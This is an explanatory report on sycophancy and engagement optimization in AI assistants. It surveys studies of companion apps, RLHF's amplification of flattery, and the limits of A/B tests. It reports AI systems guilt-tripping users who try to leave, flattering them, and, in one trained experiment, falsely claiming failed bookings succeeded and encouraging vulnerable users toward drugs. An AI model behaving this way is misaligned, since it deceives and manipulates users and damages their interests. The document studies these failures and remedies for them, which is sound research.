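Companion apps are a harder test of preference, because the conversation is the product. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, analyzed 36,027 turns of conversation between 52 people and Replika, a companion chatbot, over 21 days. It compared what users said and did with how much they liked the interactions and how their well-being changed.

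How much users liked the interactions did not correlate with their well-being. Users who praised the chatbot or described a closer relationship with it tended to like the interactions more, but so did those who expressed distress, criticized themselves or kept returning to the same negative thoughts. Largely different signs of distress were associated with declining self-esteem and social health and increasing loneliness.

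Fifty-two people are too few to rule out a link between preference and well-being. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.27 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a weak link could easily go unnoticed. The thesis supports the modest conclusion that a company shouldn't assume such a link without checking.

The conversations came from a larger trial for which Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 people (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). They found no significant effect of the chatbot on people's social health over the 21 days. This somewhat eases the fear that companion apps quickly damage friendships, but again it isn't evidence that the apps help.

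### Goodbyes and follow-up offers

A chatbot can also lengthen a conversation by making it awkward to leave or tempting to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say it was leaving.

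In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, said they felt neglected, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no manipulative replies, so companions don't have to behave this way.

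The researchers then tested these replies on people. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 participants said goodbye, received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
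| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer, often against their wishes. About three-quarters of those who sent at least one more message after such a reply repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed partly out of politeness. In a repeat test with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment.

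Tracking retention would expose some of these tactics, because people resent a chatbot that begs or grabs and say they would quit. But the hint prolonged conversations the most and did not measurably increase the intention to quit. A company that tested all five replies and discarded the ones that drove users away would keep the hint. Intentions stated after reading a single exchange only roughly predict real cancellations, though, and people might tire of the hint after seeing it many times.

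*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of chat logs involving delusions, found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation in an unusual group of users. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to turn romantic.

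General assistants rarely pressure users to stay, but they often end an answer by offering to do something else. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an "engagement hook" as any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. They tested 26 models on messages likely to provoke hooks and eight other faults, such as flattery. The best model, Grok-4.7, failed 13.8% of the checks, but that figure covers all nine faults, so it doesn't show how often the model used hooks. Across the models, the most common faults were failing to admit to being an AI, offering themselves in place of human company and flattering the user.

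An offer to continue can be useful. After writing the formula for the lunch business, an assistant might offer to work out the lowest price at which an order makes money, which the user can easily accept or decline. The offer would be a hook if the assistant noticed that every order loses money but, instead of saying so, asked whether the user wants to hear about one mistake that ruins many lunch businesses. The user would probably say yes, and the company would record another message.

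## How does training on user feedback produce flattery?

A model in training writes far more answers than people could read, so developers replace human ratings with scores from a preference model, which has learned from people's choices between answers. If those choices lean slightly towards agreeable answers, the scores will too, and training can turn this slight bias into a strong tendency.

### Turning choices into scores

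Suppose a developer shows many people the lunch plan with answers A and B and asks which is better. The preference model gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance that someone picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developer adjusts the preference model until its scores make the choices people made as likely as possible. If 55% of people picked A, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

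In practice the preference model is trained on most prompts only once, so it has to learn from features that many winning answers share. A model that was never trained on a lunch plan may still score praise for one highly. The formula also doesn't capture why people chose an answer. A lead of 0.2 could come from people who barely care, or from a group in which 55% insist on praise and 45% on criticism.

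### How a small lead grows

The developer then trains the assistant towards higher scores, usually with a brake that keeps it close to the model it started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method described here.) If the training works perfectly, it changes the probability of each answer like this:

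new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes against the brake. For two kinds of answer, the formula becomes:

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × lead)

Suppose the model starts by flattering 20% of users with plans like this one, and every flattering answer leads every candid one by 0.2.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of flattering answers |
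|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Only 55 people in 100 preferred flattery, but after strong training 93 users in 100 get it. Training multiplies the odds of flattery, so it adds little if the starting model almost never flatters. Real scores also vary within each kind of answer, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can lead strong training to increase flattery even if flattering answers score low on average.

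Shapira and colleagues measured how often public preference models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each question, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of N replies, agreement rose with N on those questions and fell on the others. A single preference model can therefore push an assistant towards correcting users on most questions and towards agreeing with them on a large minority.

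Some of the lean toward flattery may come from raters who share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the lean is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but every thumbs-up is a rating of that kind. The user with the lunch plan, for example, believes in the plan before reading either answer.

### How much weight approval can carry

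Developers often combine several scores into one reward. Suppose the candid answer to the lunch plan scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries a weight of *w* and quality carries the rest, the totals are:

Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above one third. At 30%, the candid answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 40%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. This change reverses which answer the training favors, though a developer might regard it as minor. The best-known case of a developer giving approval more weight is the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, for which OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

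The one-third threshold holds only if the quality score accounts for the missing cost of drivers. If it doesn't, and both answers score 0.7 for quality, the flattering answer wins whenever approval has any weight. Developers can raise the threshold by having the candid answer praise the menu first. If that raises its approval to 0.7, the flattering answer wins only when approval has more than half the weight.

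Meta combines such signals in its live social chatbots. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, the main reward came from trained annotators' choices, because users' own signals were noisy. Models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes helped select training examples. In version 12, optimization went too far. The preference model favored the new version over the old in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

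That check catches answers that score well but people don't enjoy. It would miss flattery that people do enjoy, because the score and engagement would rise together. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) goes further and proposes that deployed models learn continually from their conversations, although its experiments used a fixed dataset.

### What people's choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the classic evidence that human choices favor answers that agree with the user, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of human choices, had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and tested which features predicted the chosen answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being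 chosen by more than about 6%. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, so Answer B would probably do better if it showed the loss on each order instead of only calling the plan unprofitable. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the endorsement still scored above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the researchers optimized answers against this preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

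Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is smaller and much less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets and separated cases where the user deserved agreement from cases where they didn't. The last column of the table shows the more agreeable answers' winning margin, in percentage points, for false claims about moral or personal matters.

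| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Margin on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. When the answers differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third, so the 55% in the invented example is realistic. Much of this preference appears in cases where the user is right, and people have good reason to prefer an answer that confirms a correct claim. But a preference model trained on these cases may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

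The large margin among Chatbot Arena's users fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but supports it only weakly, because the three collections also differ in their topics and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the choices but did not train a model on them.

### Flattery that was there before

Models learn some of their sycophancy before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training.

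Human preferences may still be a cause. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of those example answers, so the small models may have learned flattery from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, and that larger models may behave differently.

The effect of training also depends on the kind of agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models that had only been pretrained moved towards an answer that someone suggested in the question, and they moved further when that person was a professor than when the source was unreliable. But these models mostly kept their answer when the user merely objected, while every version with further training backed down more often.

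So an assistant that accepts the user's remark that drivers won't cost much may have learned to do so from ordinary text. Giving the right figure and then dropping it when the user objects seems to be learned later in training. The pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested did often back down, though, possibly because the test followed the first objection with arguments and citations. Both stages can matter under Shapira and colleagues' formula, since preference training multiplies whatever flattery the earlier stages produced.

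### Flattering a few users or everyone

Users don't all want the same thing, so a model can either flatter the people who reward flattery or flatter everyone a little more.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In one setting, an assistant tried to book trips but hit an error that the user couldn't see, and it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to go back to something harmful, such as drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

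Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change, presumably because they contain so few of the cues that trigger it. The experiment involved no real people, so it can't show how many users would give such ratings or how recognizable those users would be.

A model can target flattery at the users who want it only if it has clues about who they are. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed those clues in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a model to comfort simulated users, with each user's emotional reaction as the reward, and varied the share of users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they tested the model on 1,000 Reddit quarrels. Before training, it sided with 34% of the posters whom Reddit readers had judged at fault. Every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised that figure by three or four points. Training with no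 validation-seekers left it unchanged.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. Among posters at fault, the rate at which the model sided with them rose 11 points for those who wanted to hear if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request. The model could still tell who was at fault about as well as before, but it had become more willing to side with posters whether or not they were at fault. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model went back to targeting its flattery at users who wanted it, and sided with validation-seekers almost every time.

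Ordinary ratings are probably closer to the second experiment, since few people say that they want flattery. Someone who would have preferred the truth about their lunch plan then gets praise because other users liked being praised. The evidence so far comes only from simulated users and mostly from one small model.

### What memory adds

An assistant that remembers its users has some of the clues that Zhang and colleagues' model lacked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed just before each message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement.

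The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a model can evidently have a profile without being much affected by it. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it built poor profiles. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for an error that only an assistant with a memory can make, confirming that it remembers something the user never told it.

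Knowing about the user could also improve the advice. An assistant that remembers the user's savings can say how many months of losses they would cover. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out, or summarizing them differently, when a task requires correcting the user. Leaving the profile out would remove the savings figure as well as the information that encourages agreement. A summary could avoid this by keeping facts about the user and dropping their opinions.

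### Rewards for accuracy and written principles

The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy separately, so that approval carries less weight. This works well where someone can check the answer, as when calculating delivery costs. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) avoids the need for an answer key by computing a reward from the model's own outputs. On one set of questions, sycophancy fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. But if those outputs consistently treated drivers as costing nothing, this reward would preserve the mistake.

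*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most training remedies for flattery build their signal from correct answers. They are therefore of little use for questions such as whether to forgive a brother or leave a job, which have no correct answer to check against.

Written principles apply more widely, because a model can judge any answer against them, but they don't always work as their writers intend. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model called Gemma chose between answers using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because this reward model scored each quality separately, the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty, which made the trained model less sensitive to users' opinions.

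Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training a model on well-meaning values can encourage sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading instructions, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony included "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to follow 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that were likely to increase sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The results suggest that a principle asking for kindness should also cover cases where the kind answer is false.

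### Better data and penalties for agreement

Developers can also correct the choices before fitting a preference model to them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative annotators and reweighting the data so that it doesn't reward agreement when the user is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for biases that depend on raters' state when they choose. Ratings from people who already know how the advice turned out would reveal mistakes that nobody could see at first.

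Raters other than the user have no stake in the user's plan, but they still need expertise. The crowdworkers in Sharma, Tong and colleagues' study judged other people's misconceptions, and they too were less reliable on harder ones.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) avoids relying on raters by training a model to give the same answer whether or not the user states a preference. The target answers have to come from the current model, because training on an older model's answers can make the current one less capable. The method suits remarks that shouldn't change the answer, such as a user saying they love their plan, but it would be a mistake to apply it to relevant facts, such as the user's sister agreeing to do the deliveries for free.

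Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims:

corrected reward = r − λ × agreement, when the user is wrong

In the invented example, λ is 0.2, equal to the lead that flattery had, so the share of flattering answers stays at 20% however hard the developer trains. The penalty doesn't remove the existing flattery, just as the standard preference model in the Claude study left the share of disempowering answers roughly unchanged.

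To apply it, a developer needs a detector that recognizes agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong. Soft agreement is easy to miss, and training tends to push the model toward whatever the detector misses. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings and began to talk people out of travelling. It asked one user whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on safety tests.

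### Disagreeing for show

A developer who can't tell when users are wrong might penalize all agreement, and a model could avoid that penalty by objecting to everything. Suppose a user fixes their plan for a lunch business so that every order makes money. An assistant trained this way might still warn of unspecified risks or find fault with the menu. It would look like an improvement on a test that only counts agreement.

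Some models that resist users' suggestions also resist good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 was rejecting corrections it should have accepted. Sonnet 5 accepted such corrections, but it also accepted many wrong suggestions.

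A model can accept users' corrections without giving in as readily to their mistakes. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a hesitant user suggest the right answer. Models trained with its method, which rewards reasoning about uncertainty, accepted the correction between 65% and 80% of the time while still resisting wrong suggestions.

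Zhang and colleagues' distinction between lowering the bar for siding with a user and losing the ability to tell cases apart also applies to remedies. Before any training, their model sided with 34% of the posters who were at fault and 61% of those who weren't. A remedy that only raised the bar would reduce both figures, so the model would criticize more people who had done nothing wrong. A developer could check for this by having the same hopeful user submit the lunch plan twice, once with the drivers' pay and once without, and counting how often the assistant objects only to the plan that loses money.

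## What can an A/B test show about users' interests?

Online companies usually test a change on some of their users before deciding whether to launch it. For an AI assistant, the change might be new training that makes it flatter users less, or that unintentionally makes it flatter them more. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

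### How a test runs

Suppose a company has built a more encouraging version of its assistant. It randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the current one, and keeps each person on the same version for every visit. When Meta tested its social chatbots, it typically gave each version 10% of its traffic, according to *CharacterFlywheel*.

Before the test begins, the company chooses a primary metric, such as the share of users who return within a week, and sets the end date. A team that checks the results every day and stops at the first good one will often mistake luck for an effect.

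Any two groups of people differ a little by chance, so a statistical test calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if both versions performed equally well. Companies commonly accept a result when that figure is below 5%. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) recommends A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About one in twenty of these should show a "significant" difference, and if far more do, the testing system has a fault.

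The company also needs a rule for turning the results into a decision. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses. It recommends a launch only if the change meets all four of these conditions:

| Type of metric | Example at Spotify | Condition for launch |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one improves |
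| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | The test shows that any loss is within a set margin |
| Deterioration | Share of users who have a crash | The test doesn't show that any metric got worse |
| Quality | Whether the groups have the planned sizes | No sign of a fault in the test itself |

A change with inconclusive test results fails the guardrail condition but passes the deterioration condition. This happens, for example, when a test is too small to show whether podcast listening fell.

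Guardrails therefore make good changes harder to launch. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the change will pass all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The company can raise these odds by enlarging the test.

### What randomization establishes

Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences, even in traits the company never measured, such as loneliness or plans to quit a job. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference. The OpenAI and MIT trial couldn't show what heavy use caused, because participants chose how long to talk.

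An A/B test measures how a new version affects the company's metric for the users tested, over the period of the test. If more people return with the new version than with the old one, the change caused the increase, but the test doesn't show why.

Some metrics also lose part of the benefit of randomization. *CharacterFlywheel* measured the depth of engagement only among people who used the chatbot during the test. Suppose half the users send 2 messages a week and the other half send 10, for an average of 6. A new version that drives away everyone who sends 2 would raise the average to 10, although nobody writes more than before. Meta also tracked the breadth of engagement, the average share of periods in which people used the chatbot at all, and that would fall.

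### Bing's worse results

Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft describe an experiment in which a bug gave Bing users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked relevant by comparison.

There was nothing wrong with the randomization, and the bug really did cause both increases. But two of Bing's main goals were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so a team that judged the experiment by queries and revenue would have launched the bug. To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

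queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of queries a search engine receives equals the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to compare the groups in a test, because the company decides how many users each group has. Queries per session should fall if people find things faster, but it also falls if they give up. Bing therefore adopted sessions per user as its key metric, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often.

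Suppose people normally have 5 sessions a month with 2 queries each, and the bug raises this to 2.2 queries. Total queries rise from 10 to 11, but sessions stay at 5, so the new metric shows no gain. If people then lose patience and have only 4 sessions, total queries fall to 8.8. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Sigerson and colleagues cite a later study in which Bing made its results worse on purpose. Users put more effort into the same tasks, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

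Sessions per user would work less well for an assistant, because one that took four visits to produce a single spreadsheet formula would score higher than one that took a single visit. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks, but had no good way to identify them. Tasks may be easier to identify with an assistant, because people tend to explain what they are trying to do.

### How Google measured what users learn

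Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but people may learn to ignore them. Suppose Google shows 20% more ads and users gradually become 25% less likely to click on each one. Clicks rise by nearly 20% in the first week but eventually fall to 10% below their original level, because 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9.

Running the test for longer doesn't neatly separate these two effects, because the treatment group still sees more ads while it learns to ignore them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how their team at Google solved this problem. After the test, which usually lasted about three months, they showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned during the test.

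The drawback is having to wait until the end, so the team also showed the changed ads to a new random set of users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same ads as the long-term treatment group, but only the long-term group had had time to get used to them. The team compared the two groups each day to see how the learning progressed. It tracked ten changes to the ads system and found that users' willingness to click settled at a new level in each case.

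Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove this learning. Quality meant how relevant an ad was and how good its landing page was. The team used short-term measures of ad quality to predict long-term effects, and built the predictions into a new criterion for judging experiments. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

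An assistant's developer could use this design by giving one group of users a flattering assistant and another a candid one for three months, then giving both groups the same assistant and comparing how often they check what it tells them. A difference would show that the groups had learned to trust an assistant to different degrees.

Bing and Google could correct their metrics because users eventually reacted to the worse product by searching elsewhere or ignoring the ads. But the user who believes the assistant's praise for their lunch plan has no reason to react until they run out of money.

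### A test that lasts a week

Experiments typically last three days to three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Short ones usually indicate the long-run direction of an effect. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

This is reassuring about short tests in general, but less so about tests of flattery. The Netflix analysis compared early and late measurements of the company's own outcomes, so it doesn't show that either measured what was good for viewers. Reversals also tend to occur with particular kinds of change, including changes to content quality. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. Changing how honestly an assistant answers is probably more like changing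 content quality than adding a new button.

Even when an effect keeps the same direction, its size can change a lot over time. Workshop participants said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size along a simple exponential curve, a seven-day test would measure only about 15% of it. Novelty, by contrast, inflates early effects. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use initially rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

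### When a better assistant scores worse

Users also change what they ask for once they learn what an assistant can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show that this can make the better model lose an A/B test. In each group, 100 people ask for a routine email, such as one to reschedule a meeting. Those who get an unusable draft give up, those who get a passable one ask for another routine email, and those who get an excellent one ask for something harder, such as an email raising a concern about their team's direction.

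| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts of routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Excellent drafts of routine emails | 10% | 80% |
| Usable drafts of difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Usable drafts over both rounds | 87% | 81% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of email, but it scores lower overall because its users trusted it with harder ones. Similarly, someone who gets useful criticism of their lunch plan might come back with a question about a commercial lease, which is more likely to go badly.

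A company could therefore raise its score by steering people towards easy requests. A short test can also miss a real improvement if people have learned from the old model not to ask for what the new one does well. Some companies discard the first few days of data to avoid novelty effects, but that gives more weight to the later days, when the groups may be attempting quite different tasks. Li proposes reporting results for each kind of task, along with how often people attempted it.

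### Averages and rare harms

Suppose a more encouraging assistant makes 95 users in 100 better off by 1 point on a well-being scale, and makes the other five, who were about to make a big decision, worse off by 10 points. The average rises by 0.45 points, so the test counts as a success.

Averages did hide such differences at LinkedIn, at least in how much people used the site. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) analyzed thousands of the company's experiments and found that changes with no average effect often affected some users. In one case, promoting a feature did no average harm to the rest of the site but made people's use of it more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually canceled the change.

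A serious but rare harm is hard to detect even when the company measures it directly. In this invented test, each version has 10,000 users:

| Outcome | Current version | New version | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| User returns within the set period | 4,000 (40%) | 4,200 (42%) | 2.9 |
| User suffers a serious harm | 10 (0.1%) | 20 (0.2%) | 1.8 |

Here z is the difference between the two rates divided by the typical size of a chance difference:

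z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is their average and n is the number of users in each group. By the usual standard, z has to exceed 1.96. The rise in retention clearly passes. The doubling of the harm doesn't, so a report on the test might describe it as "not significant". Yet if these are the true rates, launching the new version to 100 million users would harm 100,000 more people. The result is compatible with no increase at all, and also with an increase of about 200,000.

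A company that tested only for a rise in harm could lower the threshold to about 1.64, and this result would exceed it. But a company that watches many metrics has to raise the threshold again to avoid frequent false alarms. A simulation by Schultzberg and colleagues split the 5% allowance for false alarms across 14 checks, which puts the threshold at about 2.7.

By the 1.96 standard, a test with 10,000 users in each group would miss a true doubling of the harm rate more than half the time. To detect it four times in five, the company would need about 23,500 users in each group, or about 235,000 if the harm were one-tenth as common.

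It could also make the harm a guardrail and launch only if the test shows that the rate has risen by less than, say, 0.05 percentage points. The new version would fail, but with 10,000 users in each group, most harmless changes would fail too, because the test couldn't rule out a rise of that size. The test would need about 50,000 users in each group to pass a harmless change 80% of the time.

A large company could test each version on 10 million people. There would then be 10,000 cases with one version and 20,000 with the other, a difference too large to be due to chance. But this only helps if the company can count the cases automatically. If staff have to read conversations or interview people to find them, the company may not be able to afford even 10,000 users in each group.

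### People and results outside the data

An assistant's answers also affect people who aren't in the test. If it tells a man he was right to announce his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, some of the harm falls on the brother and his wife, and the company has no data on them. Hohnhold and colleagues mention a similar limit at Google, where an experiment on users can't measure the effects on advertisers.

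Often the user's own result is missing too, as with the failed lunch business. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) acknowledge this gap. Their method predicts whether users will return to an assistant within six hours, and they warn that "Engagement is not user welfare". Surveys and delayed ratings could supply some of the missing results.

### Holdout groups

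One remedy for short tests is a *holdout group*, a set of users who go without a company's changes for a long time. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that platforms use holdouts to measure the combined effect of many experiments, and uses Facebook's holdout to study advertising. If an assistant's developer kept 1% of users on an older version for a year, some of the lunch businesses would have time to fail, and the developer could survey both groups about how their decisions had turned out.

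To run a holdout, the company has to maintain the old version and withhold real improvements from the people who use it. Sigerson and colleagues add that the product given to everyone else keeps changing, so a difference after a year may be due to any of dozens of updates. A long test of one suspect change would be easier to interpret, but if the change is harmful, the people who get it are exposed to the harm for longer.

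### Early measures that predict later ones

Most companies can't wait a year, so they use a *surrogate*, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome, such as Google's ad-quality measures. The simplest surrogate is the outcome itself measured early, such as first-week visits used to predict visits over six months. Workshop participants said this is often hard to improve on.

Finding a surrogate in ordinary usage records is risky because early use can predict later use without causing it. For example, people with more free time use a product more both this week and next year. In a 21-month experiment on ads at the music service Pandora, several such methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, and some got the direction wrong. Learning how a surrogate relates to long-term effects from past long-run experiments is safer, but these experiments are costly and slow. Each of Google's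 data points took about three months, so Hohnhold and colleagues had what they called "extremely small data".

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once teams target the surrogate itself. Suppose that people who are active on day seven usually stay for months. A team could send everyone a notification that day and raise day-seven activity without keeping anyone for longer. An assistant that ended the first week's conversations with a cliffhanger might have the same effect.

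The outcome the company uses to check the surrogate also matters. Li and colleagues at Meta tested their predictions on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, and never predicted a rise where the experiment found a fall, or the reverse. That is impressive, but they were predicting seven days of engagement. A surrogate for users' interests would need long-run data on something closer to those interests, which few companies seem to collect.

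Simulating users with language models would add another source of uncertainty. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the simulated response has to predict people's short-term behavior, which has to predict the long-term outcome.

### Looking at subgroups

Breaking the results down by group can reveal users who respond differently from the average. Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, describe tools that do this at Snap, for example by country or type of phone.

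The more groups a company examines, the more false alarms it gets. With 20 independent groups and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Xie and colleagues' method limits the share of false discoveries, but stricter standards also make real harms easier to miss. The groups are also small. If 1% of users are deciding whether to leave a job, a test that shows each version to 10,000 people includes only about 100 of them per version. The company would also have to identify them from their conversations, which many would consider an invasion of privacy.

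LinkedIn measures how unequally people use the site and compares the results between versions, so it doesn't have to choose groups in advance. Every month, staff pick out the experiments that affected inequality most and discuss them with the teams that ran them. This can reveal a problem in a group nobody thought to check. But the method suits LinkedIn better than an AI assistant, because low use of LinkedIn may mean that someone is missing out on jobs, while an assistant's worst-affected users may be among those who use it most.

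### Reviewers who can block a launch

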